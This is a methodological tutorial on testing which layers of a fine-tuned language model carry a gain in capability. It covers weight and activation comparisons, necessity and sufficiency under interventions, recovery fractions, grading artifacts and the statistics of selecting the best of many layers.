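# How to Test Whether a Fine-Tuned Network's Capability Depends on Particular Layers

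## What it means to say that a capability is in certain layers

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large, general body of data. Developers use it to give a language model a new skill or strengthen an existing one, such as following instructions or solving school mathematics. The network before fine-tuning is called the base model, and the network after it is called the fine-tuned model. The gain is the difference between their scores on a chosen measure.

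Researchers who study such pairs often place the new skill in particular layers. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, conclude that effective alignment, by which they mostly mean the ability to follow instructions, is "architecturally localized rather than distributed", and they place it in the middle layers. Knowing which few layers to work on would help anyone who wants to update, inspect or undo a skill without working on the whole network. But "the capability is in layer 14" can mean at least four things, and good evidence for one may be poor evidence for the other three.

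### What a layer does

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Its layers then process these vectors in order. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "it" can take in information from the noun "it" refers to. The feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately.

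Neither part overwrites the vector; each adds its output to it. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying the inside of language models, layer $l$ computes

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l})$$

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

if one leaves out the steps that rescale the numbers. The running vector $x$ is the residual stream, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) traces the name to this habit of adding to the input instead of replacing it. After the last layer the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token.

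Because of the addition, a layer's contribution is the stream after it minus the stream before it. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) uses this definition and finds that in Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model from Meta, the contributions shrink sharply relative to the stream near the middle of the network and stay small until the last few layers. The addition also lets a researcher remove one layer while the later layers still receive the stream, which makes many experiments on layers possible. But each layer's input depends on what the earlier layers added, so a change in layer 5 alters what layers 6 to 32 compute, even if their own weights (the stored numbers that fix what a layer does) haven't changed.

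### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights but not its architecture. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example answers, and training makes those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that receive a high reward more probable.

Developers also choose which weights training can change. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) keep a weight matrix $W$ fixed and learn a correction to it, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices with few entries. The developer decides which layers receive adapters, so with LoRA the location of the change is partly a design decision.

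The kind of training matters for any claim about location. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), which counts a weight as unchanged if it stays within a tolerance that scales with its size, reports 36% to 92% for reinforcement learning and typically 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues found the weights changed by reinforcement learning spread about evenly over nearly all layers, but *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that most of the updates fall in the intermediate layers.

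Part of this sparsity comes from the number format. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero training signal at every step of reinforcement learning, yet about 99% of single-step updates disappear when the weights are rounded to bfloat16, the coarse 16-bit format in which the models compute. An "unchanged" weight may therefore have received updates too small to change its rounded value.

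### Four questions in one sentence

Someone who says that a capability is in layer 14 could be answering any of these questions:

- Which layers changed most during fine-tuning?
- Which layers does the fine-tuned model need in order to perform?
- Which layers' changes carry the gain?
- Which layers could have learned the capability if training had changed nothing else?

A hypothetical 32-layer model scores 40% on a mathematics test before fine-tuning and 70% after, a gain of 30 points. The table, whose numbers are also invented, shows how much the answers can differ for this model.

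| Layer | Weight change (average layer = 1) | Score of the fine-tuned model without this layer | Score of the fine-tuned model with this layer's base weights back in place | Score of the base model after training only this layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | **3%** | 69% | 46% |
| 8 | 0.7 | 63% | 67% | **57%** |
| 14 | 1.1 | 55% | **58%** | 52% |
| 30 | **2.8** | 66% | 69% | 43% |

Four researchers could each measure this model correctly and name four different layers. Fine-tuning changed layer 30 most, but restoring its base weights lowers the score by only one point, perhaps because the change mainly affected the wording of the answers, which the test does not score. Layer 2 is the one the model cannot do without, but the base model also needed it (suppose it assembles words out of fragments), and fine-tuning hardly changed it. Restoring the base weights of layer 14 removes 12 of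 the 30 points gained, more than for any other layer in the table. Layer 8 learns the skill best when only one layer is trained, although in the actual run, which trained all the layers, most of the solution ended up in other layers.

Zhao and colleagues found something similar in real models. In OLMo2-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, the change in the attention weights grew from about 0.05 in the early layers to over 0.10 in the last one, which alone would suggest that the capability is in the last layers. But when they trained adapters in one fifth of the layers at a time, adapters in the first or last fifth did poorly. Training a single inner fifth of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 gave 37.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 28% for adapters in every layer. In the smallest OLMo2, training only the last fifth gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for every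 layer.

They also exchanged blocks of layers between the two models, which helps show which changes produce the gain, but the effects were tiny. Putting fine-tuned layers into the first or last fifth of the base OLMo2-13B lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by 0.001 and 0.002 respectively, and putting them in the middle raised it by 0.003. Zhao and colleagues base their argument on the similar pattern across datasets and models, but a change of three questions in a thousand is very weak evidence of where a capability is located.

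Separate experiments also suggest that the layers that change most during fine-tuning can differ from those where training is most useful. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, measured how far the internal activations moved in 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models. The movement was concentrated near the output in every standard run except one. *DiaBlo* (2025), which proposes training only diagonal blocks of the weight matrices, includes a test on Llama3-8B in which only eight consecutive layers were trained at a time. Accuracy on GSM8K was 60.67% for the first eight layers, 58.92% for the second eight, 40.47% for the third eight, and 31.63% for the last eight. The two studies used different models and training, so the contrast is only suggestive.

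Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that knowing where a model seems to store a fact is almost no help in choosing which layer to edit to change it. They estimated which layers held each of 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew, then tried to overwrite each fact by editing one layer or another. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in how well the edits worked. Adding the estimated location of the fact raised that to 94.8%.

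### Correlational and causal evidence

Evidence is correlational when a researcher observes that two things go together without altering either. For example, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) correlates the size of the weight change at each depth in the network with the improvement in accuracy across many fine-tuned models. The correlation is strongest at about 60% of the depth, which the study takes to suggest that the middle layers play a pivotal part. That may well be true, but training data that happened to suit the test could have produced both larger changes in those layers and better scores, without one causing the other.

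Activation size has the same weakness when used as evidence. Zhang and colleagues point out that a large activation may not affect the output, because a later layer may cancel it.

Causal evidence comes from an intervention: the researcher changes one thing, leaves the rest of the set-up alone, and measures what happens to the output. If $F$ is the score and $o$ some part of the model, the effect of setting $o$ to another value $\tilde{o}$ is

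$$\Delta F = F(\text{do}(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})) - F(o)$$

where "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposed, as opposed to one that merely occurred. The notation belongs to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causation, which ranks questions on a ladder: whether two things go together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether, in one particular case, a different value would have led to a different outcome. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, used the ladder to grade 186 claims from 50 papers about the inside of models. Roughly half of the claims could bear a reading stronger than the method behind them supported. They blame unsettled vocabulary more than unreliable findings.

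An intervention still has to fit the question. Removing layer 2 from the invented model is a valid causal experiment with a very large effect, but it doesn't show where the gain came from.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Causal claims about layers rely mainly on the words "sufficient" and "necessary", which authors use differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a component sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. But the test it proposes is much weaker, because it copies one component's activation into a run where the rest of the network is still working. A 32-layer model with only layer 14 active would produce gibberish, so no single layer is literally sufficient for anything interesting. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) say instead that an activation can be "sufficient to restore"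 a behaviour or "necessary to maintain" it. This wording is safer because it implies a starting state against which the effect is judged.

For fine-tuning, the definitions need a stated starting model and a stated intervention. Let $S$ be a set of layers. $S$ is necessary for the gain, under a given intervention, if applying that intervention to $S$ in the fine-tuned model brings the score down to the base level:

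$$\text{score}(\text{fine-tuned model, altered at } S) \approx \text{score}(\text{base model})$$

$S$ is sufficient for the gain if an intervention on $S$ in the base model brings the score up to the fine-tuned level:

$$\text{score}(\text{base model, altered at } S) \approx \text{score}(\text{fine-tuned model})$$

Both properties come in degrees, which researchers can express as a recovery fraction, the share of the gain that the altered model shows. A claim about either property has to name the intervention because different interventions can lead to opposite conclusions. In the invented model, removing layer 2 destroys the gain along with everything else the model can do, while restoring layer 2's base weights reduces the gain by one point.

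A layer can be necessary without being sufficient. Suppose fine-tuning changes layer 9 to mark every quantity in a mathematics problem, and layer 14 to combine the marked quantities. Undoing either change removes the gain. But replacing only the base model's layer 14 with the fine-tuned one produces no gain, because there are no marks for it to combine.

The reverse happens when two layers have each learned the whole capability. Each is sufficient, because either one alone would lift the base model to 70%, but neither is necessary, because the fine-tuned model can lose either one without getting worse. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these two cases as AND gates and OR gates. They add that real networks contain backup components that become active when another component fails, so disabling an important component can make it look unnecessary.

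With weights, necessity and sufficiency are linked. A fine-tuned model with the base version of layer 14 is the same network as a base model with the fine-tuned version of everything except layer 14. Showing that the change in layer 14 is necessary therefore means showing that all the other changes together are not sufficient. This doesn't establish what the change in layer 14 can do by itself.

Joshi and colleagues would object to calling any of this necessity. They reserve the word for claims at the top of the causal ladder, that for one particular input the output would have been different without $S$. Establishing such a claim requires a model of what stays fixed in the imagined case. The definition above concerns only an average score on a stated test under a stated intervention, which an ordinary experiment can measure. It therefore supports no conclusion about a single answer, and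 it does not show that $S$ is the only set of layers that would pass.

| Question | Kind of test that answers it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which layers changed most? | Comparing the weights or activations of the base and fine-tuned models | Descriptive; correlational once a researcher relates the change to the gain |
| Which layers does the fine-tuned model need in order to perform? | Ablation; activation patching within the fine-tuned model | Causal, about the finished model |
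| Which layers' changes carry the gain? | Exchanging layers between the two models; cross-model patching | Causal, about the difference between the two models |
| Which layers could have learned the capability if training had changed nothing else? | Training with all other layers frozen | Causal, about the training process |

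## Defining the capability and measuring the gain

Every experiment on layers compares an altered model with the base model and the fine-tuned model. If the gap between the base and fine-tuned models is small, noisy or an accident of grading, altering layers won't give a reliable result. Researchers should decide on the whole set-up and write it down before seeing any scores, because later choices tend to favour the layer they hoped to find. The table gives the set-up for the example from the last section, whose details and numbers are all invented.

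| What to fix | In the running example (invented) |
|---|---|
| Task | School mathematics problems in words, each with one number as its answer |
| Pair of models | A 32-layer base model (40% correct) and the same network after full fine-tuning on worked solutions (70% correct) |
| Score | Share of problems with the right final answer, in whatever form the model writes it |
| Test items | 100 problems, none of them in the training data |
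| Grouping of layers | Early (1 to 10), middle (11 to 21), late (22 to 32) |
| Controls | Random sets of layers of the same size; a second task on which the two models score alike |

Clean pairs are hard to find. For *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) looked for public models that differed from a named base model only by reinforcement learning, and had to reject 12 candidates. A network also has weights outside its layers, such as the table that turns tokens into vectors. If fine-tuning changed those too, putting the base weights back into all 32 layers won't bring the score to exactly 40%, so the researcher has to decide beforehand which version of the outside weights each altered model gets.

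The second task helps identify layers like layer 2 in the hypothetical table, whose removal severely lowers performance on both tasks. An intervention that lowers mathematics and spelling scores equally has probably just damaged the model in general.

### Checking that there is something new to locate

A base model that can solve the problems will still score badly if it writes its answers somewhere the grading program doesn't check. Lyu compared four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and graded the same outputs in two ways. With programs copied from public code, the average gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics was 22.5 points. With a program that accepted a clearly stated answer in the text as well as in an answer box, the gain was 4.0 points, so 82% of the original gain came from where the models wrote their answers.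 That share was about 2% for a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe, so it has to be measured for the pair being studied by regrading its outputs.

Format-tolerant graders differ in how much they tolerate, which changes the measured gain. For one pair and one test, Lyu measured a gain of 30.6 points with a grader that read only the box, 9.8 with the tolerant one, and 1.0 with a public grader that also picked up letters elsewhere in the text. Unfinished answers can also distort the gain. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) found that one base model's attempts often ended without a final answer, a fault that reinforcement learning corrected. Duan kept only problems on which at most a quarter of the base model's attempts lacked a final answer.

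Another quick check is to put the same few solved examples in both models' prompts. The examples show the base model what the task is and what an answer looks like, without changing any weights. If four examples raised the invented base model's score from 40% to 65%, most of the 30-point gain would come from familiarity with the test. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) briefly train every model, including base models, on the format and style of the test. The gap between the fine-tuned and base models then largely disappears on reasoning tasks.

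The base model may also be able to solve a problem but do so rarely. To find out, researchers draw many answers per problem and compute pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. From $n$ attempts of which $c$ were right, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A model that solves a problem once in 20 attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning by whether they solved each problem at least once in a given number of attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead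 at 128 attempts.

A model can also succeed by guessing if it has enough attempts. On a four-option question, 16 random guesses include the right letter 99% of the time, so pass@$k$ is nearly useless for multiple choice. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. Conversely, failing 200 times doesn't prove that a model can't do something, because, as Qu (2026) points out in *Primitives and Paths*, we can't distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one with a finite sample.

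*Reachability Is Not Realization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed individual problems through training. In four comparisons, reinforcement learning produced between 11 and 68 newly correct answers, and the base model had already found all of them within 200 attempts. In one case, the ordinary score rose by 14.7 points while the share of problems solved at least once in 200 attempts fell by 13.3 points.

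A gain of this kind is still real, and one can still ask which layers it depends on. But those layers would account for how reliably the model produces a solution it already had, which is different from showing that "mathematical reasoning is in layer 14."

### The wrapper hypothesis

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argued early on that fine-tuning adds very little. In their view, it mostly leaves the model's existing capabilities in place and learns a thin transformation on top, which they call a wrapper. They define a model as having a capability if, for every input in a stated domain, a simple linear readout from some layer gives the right output. By this definition, a base model that works out an answer internally but never writes it already has the capability.

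Jain and colleagues studied small transformers whose training they controlled completely. In the main experiment, a model learned to count how often the letter *a* occurs in a string; only one in a thousand of its counting exercises concerned *b*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In the strictest version, every fine-tuning string contained one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one, and it seems to have done roughly that. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons made the fine-tuned model better at counting *a* again and worse at counting *b*. A linear readout could still recover the number of *a*s from the residual stream.

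They also fine-tuned models that wrote children's stories to stop including plot twists. One of these models put twists in 12% of its stories, as few as a control model that had never seen a twist in training. After 30 steps of training on twists, the fine-tuned model reached 56% and the control 31%, which suggests that the old ability had survived.

Wrappers were clearest when the learning rate was small and the old ability was only loosely related to the new task. When the base model already had an ability that fitted the task well, fine-tuning made the model use it more. The experiments are stronger evidence that old abilities survive than that every new ability is just a thin wrapper.

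Still, the idea matters for work on layers. Jain and colleagues often found the wrapper in the second half of the network. Undoing the changes there would remove the new skill, and a researcher might conclude that the skill was in the late layers, when those layers only added one to a count made by earlier layers.

Later work partly supports this picture. Yue and colleagues and Li and colleagues report findings that fit it for reinforcement learning, but both found exceptions for other training. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, added new patterns of reasoning, and Li and colleagues found that two recipes containing supervised fine-tuning raised the share of problems within the model's reach. For facts, *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports that the model's answers went from wrong to right for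 only 22 of 379 terms left out of the fine-tuning data, and that the base model already showed some hidden knowledge of most of those 22.

Others dispute that reinforcement learning only brings out capabilities the base model already had. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that it can build chains of reasoning absent from the base model by improving the separate steps, and *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) finds new skills only where the base model had the basic ones. Qu's proposal looks the most useful. It replaces the general question with two measurements of the base model before training: how often it produces a complete correct solution, and whether it can carry out each step when given that step alone.

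If the invented base model can do both the steps and whole problems, fine-tuning has probably amplified an existing skill. If it can do the steps but never a whole problem, the gain may be the ability to combine them. If it can't do the steps, there may be a new skill to find, although Qu warns that a model can also fail the steps because the problem was divided badly. From these results, the researcher can tell what the layers in question would have to contain, but not where the capability is located.

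### The recovery fraction

Once there is a gain worth studying, results from different interventions need a common scale. For a model altered at a set of layers $S$, the recovery fraction is

$$R(S) = \frac{\text{score}(\text{altered model}) - \text{score}(\text{base model})}{\text{score}(\text{fine-tuned model}) - \text{score}(\text{base model})}$$

In the running example, an altered model that scores 55% has $R = (55-40)/(70-40) = 0.5$. $R$ is negative if the altered model scores below the base model, and it can exceed 1.

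An altered model that keeps half of the accuracy gain hasn't necessarily kept half of the new skill. Suppose that, on a test of 100 problems, the fine-tuned model solves the 40 that the base model solved and 30 new ones. An altered model that scores 55% might solve all the old problems and 15 of the new ones, or all 30 new ones and only 25 of the old. The fraction of the gain retained is 0.5 in both cases, so it's worth reporting results on the new and old problems separately.

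The formula is unreliable when the gain is near zero. If the two models had scored 40% and 41%, an altered model at 43% would have $R = 3$, and one at 38% would have $R = -2$. Even if the two reference scores were exact, the chance error in $R$ would be the error in the altered model's score divided by the gain. With 100 items and a score near 55%, the error in the score is about 5 points, so the error in $R$ is about 0.17 for a 30-point gain and 5 for a 1-point gain.

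Lyu also divides by a gain, and includes a comparison only if the lower end of the gain's 95% interval is at least 2 points. Lyu then adds up the gains across comparisons before dividing. Both precautions also suit tests of layers. Without a clear gain, one can report the raw scores but not each layer's share of the gain.

### Noise, and the best of 32 layers

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a sample from a much larger imaginary pool. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent items right, the standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is

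$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.046$$

A score of 70% on 100 items has a standard error of 4.6 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 79%.

Picking out the best layer makes matters worse. Suppose that restoring the base weights of any single layer has no effect, so that all 32 altered models have a true accuracy of 70%, and that their errors are independent. The expected value of the largest of $m$ independent errors, in units of the standard error, is

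$$E_m = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} m\,x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the normal curve. For $m = 32$ this is about 2.07. The best layer will therefore look $2.07 \times 4.6 \approx 9.5$ points better than average, and by symmetry the worst will look 9.5 points worse. That is almost a third of the 30-point gain, so a researcher could announce that one layer carries a third of the capability when none of them carries any. The 12-point loss for layer 14 in the invented table is not far beyond this.

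Comparing the models item by item helps at no extra cost. Two versions of a network mostly succeed and fail on the same items, and that shared luck cancels in the difference (it also makes the selection effect smaller than 9.5 points when all 32 layers face the same test). If an alteration causes $l$ items to go from right to wrong and $w$ from wrong to right, the standard error of the difference is

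$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{w+l}{n} - \left(\frac{w-l}{n}\right)^2\right)}$$

Suppose that restoring layer 14 makes the network fail 15 items it had passed and pass 3 it had failed, a net loss of 12 points. Comparing the scores item by item gives a standard error of 4.1 points, while treating them as unrelated would give 6.7. The loss is therefore 2.9 standard errors rather than 1.8. But with 32 layers to choose from, dividing the usual 5% error rate by 32 raises the threshold to about 3.2 standard errors, so the loss is still not significant.

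Testing on more items would settle the question. With 1,000 items, the standard error of a 70% score falls to 1.4 points, and the best of 32 equal layers stands out by only 3 points by chance. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a paired test needs about 970 items to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time. That figure is for one comparison planned in advance, and the stricter significance threshold for 32 layers raises it to about 1,980. The items must also be independent. Miller found that treating several questions about the same passage as independent can make standard errors more than three times too small.

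A researcher can also choose the layer using one set of items and measure its effect on another. A layer that ranked highest by luck on the first set has no advantage on the second. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of a small decision-making model, selects components on some types of problem and tests them on others. Variants of the same problem should be kept in the same set.

None of this accounts for chance in the training itself. Duan evaluated 18 training runs on two base models and broke down the variation in how much each problem improved. Different runs shared 28% of this variation for one base model and 36% for the other. Sampling noise accounted for only 5% and 7%, and most of the rest was specific to a single run. These runs differed in data and algorithm, so changing only the random seed will probably matter less, but a ranking of layers from one run could be just as specific to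 that run. The only real check is to repeat the fine-tuning with several seeds and report the spread, which takes a lot of compute.

Random layer sets can be used to test a different possibility, that any 11 layers would have done as well as the middle 11. Li and colleagues tested methods that search for a good route through a network, for instance by skipping layers. Given the same number of attempts, random routes did at least as well in all 43 combinations of model and task. In the running example, one could compare the middle block with 19 random sets of 11 layers. If the layers were interchangeable, the middle block would beat all 19 only one time in 20. Since neighbouring layers may work together, the comparison should also include the 21 other unbroken runs of 11 layers.

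### Generated answers or a single token

So far the score has been accuracy on answers that the model writes out. Many experiments on a network's internals use a score taken from one position in the text instead. Before choosing a token, a model assigns each candidate a number called a logit, and the logit difference is

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{right token}) - \text{logit}(\text{wrong token})$$

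The logit difference, the right token's logit minus the wrong token's, equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. It is positive when the model gives the right token a higher probability than the wrong one, and it can replace accuracy in the recovery fraction.

The logit difference can reveal changes that accuracy misses. Suppose that for one item it is $-3$ in the base model, $+1$ in the fine-tuned model and $-0.5$ in an altered model. The altered model still prefers the wrong answer, so accuracy shows no recovery, but the logit difference has recovered $2.5/4 \approx 0.63$ of the gain from fine-tuning. Scores from token probabilities are also less noisy. In an example by Miller, using the probability of the right answer instead of one sampled answer reduces the variance by two thirds.

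However, the logit difference covers only the two chosen tokens. It can improve while a third token becomes the most likely, and a few items with very large values can dominate the average. A model may also favour the right answer when given the options and then write something else, a failure that a single-token score would miss. Li and colleagues found this failure on a substantial number of questions in 27 of 284 combinations of model and task. In six cases they examined closely, switching off the feed-forward part of one layer corrected between 68% and 92% of these failures.

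Logit difference and accuracy on generated answers differ more for mathematics, because the model writes several lines of working before the answer. To measure a logit difference at the final number, the researcher has to supply the working, and the score then mainly measures whether the model can read the answer from that working. Accuracy on generated answers also tests the model's own working, but formatting errors affect it too. The choice of measure can change which layers look important in activation patching, so it belongs in the plan along with the test items.

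## Measuring which layers changed, and why that does not settle the matter

Anyone who has the saved weights from before and after fine-tuning can subtract one set from the other to see which layers changed. This takes minutes and no further training, so it is often the first evidence in a paper about where a capability is located. But different ways of measuring the change can rank the layers differently, and none of them measures the change's effect on the score.

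### Changes in the weights

Let $W$ be a weight matrix in the base model, $W'$ the same matrix after fine-tuning, and $\Delta W = W' - W$. The Frobenius norm treats the change as one long list of numbers and takes its length:

$$\|\Delta W\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \Delta W_{ij}^2}$$

A big matrix has more entries to add up, and moving a weight from 0.01 to 0.02 matters more than moving one from 1.00 to 1.01. Many comparisons therefore divide by the size of the original weights:

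$$\text{relative change} = \frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\|W\|_F}$$

Ranking layers by relative instead of absolute change can reverse their order. In the invented 32-layer model, layer 30 changed by 2.8 units and layer 14 by 1.1. If their weights had norms of 140 and 44 in the same units (also invented), the relative changes would be 2.0% and 2.5%, and layer 14 would rank above layer 30.

Neither number shows what kind of change took place. One can write any matrix as a sum of simple operations, each of which reads one direction of the input, multiplies it by a number $\sigma_i$ and writes the result along one direction of the output. The numbers $\sigma_i$ are the singular values, and

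$$\|\Delta W\|_F^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2$$

A change with one singular value of 5 has the same norm as a change with 25 singular values of 1, but it acts strongly on one direction instead of weakly on 25. The rank of a change is its number of non-zero singular values. A low-rank adapter of width 8 can't produce a change of rank above 8.

Mukherjee and colleagues computed the rank of the changes that reinforcement learning made in four models and found that it was 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. They conclude that the updates span almost everything the matrices can represent. Rank is weak evidence for this, because a singular value of 0.0001 adds as much to the rank as one of 5, and rounding errors alone can bring a matrix close to full rank. The share of $\sum_i \sigma_i^2$ in the largest few singular values would be more informative.

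### Which weights reinforcement learning changes

A cruder measure is the share of weights that changed at all. In two of their models, Mukherjee and colleagues found that this share was similar across layers and across the separate matrices within a layer. The exception was the layer normalisation weights, a small set that rescales the stream before it enters a layer, and these hardly changed. This measure gives no reason to place the new capability in a few layers.

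They also tested whether updating only the changed weights was enough to match full training. After a full training run, they noted which weights had changed, returned to the starting model and repeated the run, updating only those weights. The second model did slightly better than the first. With DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, it averaged 41.9 on five reasoning tests, compared with 40.3 for the first model. With PRIME, which also rewards intermediate steps, it scored 72.2% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 69.8%.

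All the weights in the two models also agreed to within 0.0001, which Mukherjee and colleagues take as a sign that training had found nearly the same network twice. But the peak learning rate was 0.0000005, and the usual optimiser moves a weight by roughly that much per step. A weight would need about 200 steps in one direction to move 0.0001, so many pairs of models trained from the same starting point would probably agree this closely too. The test scores are better evidence. They indicate that a sparse set of weights can produce the gain by itself, but those weights are spread across all the layers.

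Different runs also tend to change the same weights. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run with a new random seed, about 60% of the weights changed in one run had also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. *The Path Not Taken* compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data, including mathematics and code. In the layer it examined, the overlap was again above chance, but not by much. The paper concludes that the location of the visible changes depends mainly on the base model. If so, a map of those changes is poor evidence about mathematics in particular, since training on code would give a similar map. Changes in similar locations can also differ from each other. *Sparsity Curse* reports that the updates of two reinforcement-learning models at the same layer were nearly at right angles.

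The share of changed weights also depends on the training data. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left about 7% unchanged. Training has less to change when the text already resembles the model's own output, whatever skill that text teaches.

Even the count of changed weights depends on the cut-off used. In one 7-billion-parameter model, 96% of the weights count as unchanged if differences up to 0.00001 are ignored, but only 72% do with a cut-off a thousand times smaller. *The Path Not Taken* calls any fixed cut-off unreliable, because the gaps between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers grow with the numbers. Miahi and Belilovsky put the smallest change that shows up at about 1/256 of a weight's size. For a weight of 0.01 that is 0.00004, about 13 times the learning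 rate in their experiments, so rounding hides a typical single training update.

The sparsity nearly disappears at higher precision. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), a study of how to send weight updates between machines, reports a reinforcement-learning run in which only 0.54% of the 32-bit weights were unchanged after an update. Rounding also affects comparisons between layers, because a layer with larger weights needs larger updates before any change shows. Such a layer can look less changed than its neighbours even if training applied equally large updates to all of them.

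### Changes in the activations

The alternative is to compare what the layers compute. The researcher gives the same $n$ inputs to both models and records the residual stream after a given layer. The base model's vectors form the rows of a matrix $X$ and the fine-tuned model's vectors the rows of $Y$. After subtracting the average row from each matrix, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \; \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

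CKA compares which problems the two models represent as alike and which as different. It is 1 if these patterns match and 0 if they have nothing in common, so $1 - \text{CKA}$ measures how much the representations changed.

Procrustes distance first scales both matrices to a norm of 1, then rotates (or reflects) one to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures what difference remains:

$$\Delta_P = \min_{R} \|X - YR\|_F \qquad \text{with } R^\top R = I$$

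It runs from 0, for matrices that match after rotation, to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, for unrelated ones.

Both measures suit networks trained separately from the start, whose coordinates are unrelated. A base model and its fine-tuned version share coordinates, and the later layers rely on them. If fine-tuning rotated every vector after layer 14 in the same way, both measures would show zero change, although layer 15 would receive scrambled input. They would also show zero change if fine-tuning added one fixed vector to the activations for every input, because subtracting the average removes it, yet such a shift can alter a model's behaviour considerably. For a base and fine-tuned pair, the plain length of the difference between their activations is therefore worth reporting as well.

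Billa applied both measures to models of 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters, including two that aren't transformers. Each model processed a fixed set of texts, 290 in the main experiments, before and after training. Billa measured the distance between the before and after activations at seven depths, from a tenth of the way through the network to the last layer, and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope was positive in 189 of 190 standard training runs, which means that the change tended to grow towards the output.

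But a run can have a positive slope even when its middle layers change most. One of the objectives was SimCSE, which trains a model to give two noisy copies of a sentence similar vectors and different sentences dissimilar ones. When Billa trained Pythia-160m, a small open model, with SimCSE, the Procrustes distance was 0.13 at the shallowest depth, about 1.17 through the middle and 0.57 at the last layer. That run is among the 189. The architecture also makes a large difference. The final layer's share of the summed CKA change, averaged over several kinds of training, was 98% in GPT-2 and 47% in Pythia.

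### Equalising the size of the updates

Late layers might differ most simply because training changes their weights most. The training signal starts at the output and travels backwards through the network, and it can weaken on the way. To test this, Billa rescaled the update to each layer $l$ after every training step:

$$\Delta W_l \;\leftarrow\; 0.001 \times \frac{\|W_l\|_F}{\|\Delta W_l\|_F}\,\Delta W_l$$

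Every layer then moves by 0.1% of its own size at each step, in the same direction as before. If larger updates to the late layers fully explained the slope, it should disappear. The results differed greatly between models and objectives, as these four rows show.

| Model | Training objective | Slope, standard training | Slope, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Filling in hidden words | 0.265 | 0.238 |
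| OPT-125m | Filling in hidden spans of text | 0.187 | 0.385 |
| Pythia-160m | Predicting the next token | 0.131 | -0.000 |
| GPT-2 medium | SimCSE | 0.849 | -0.006 |

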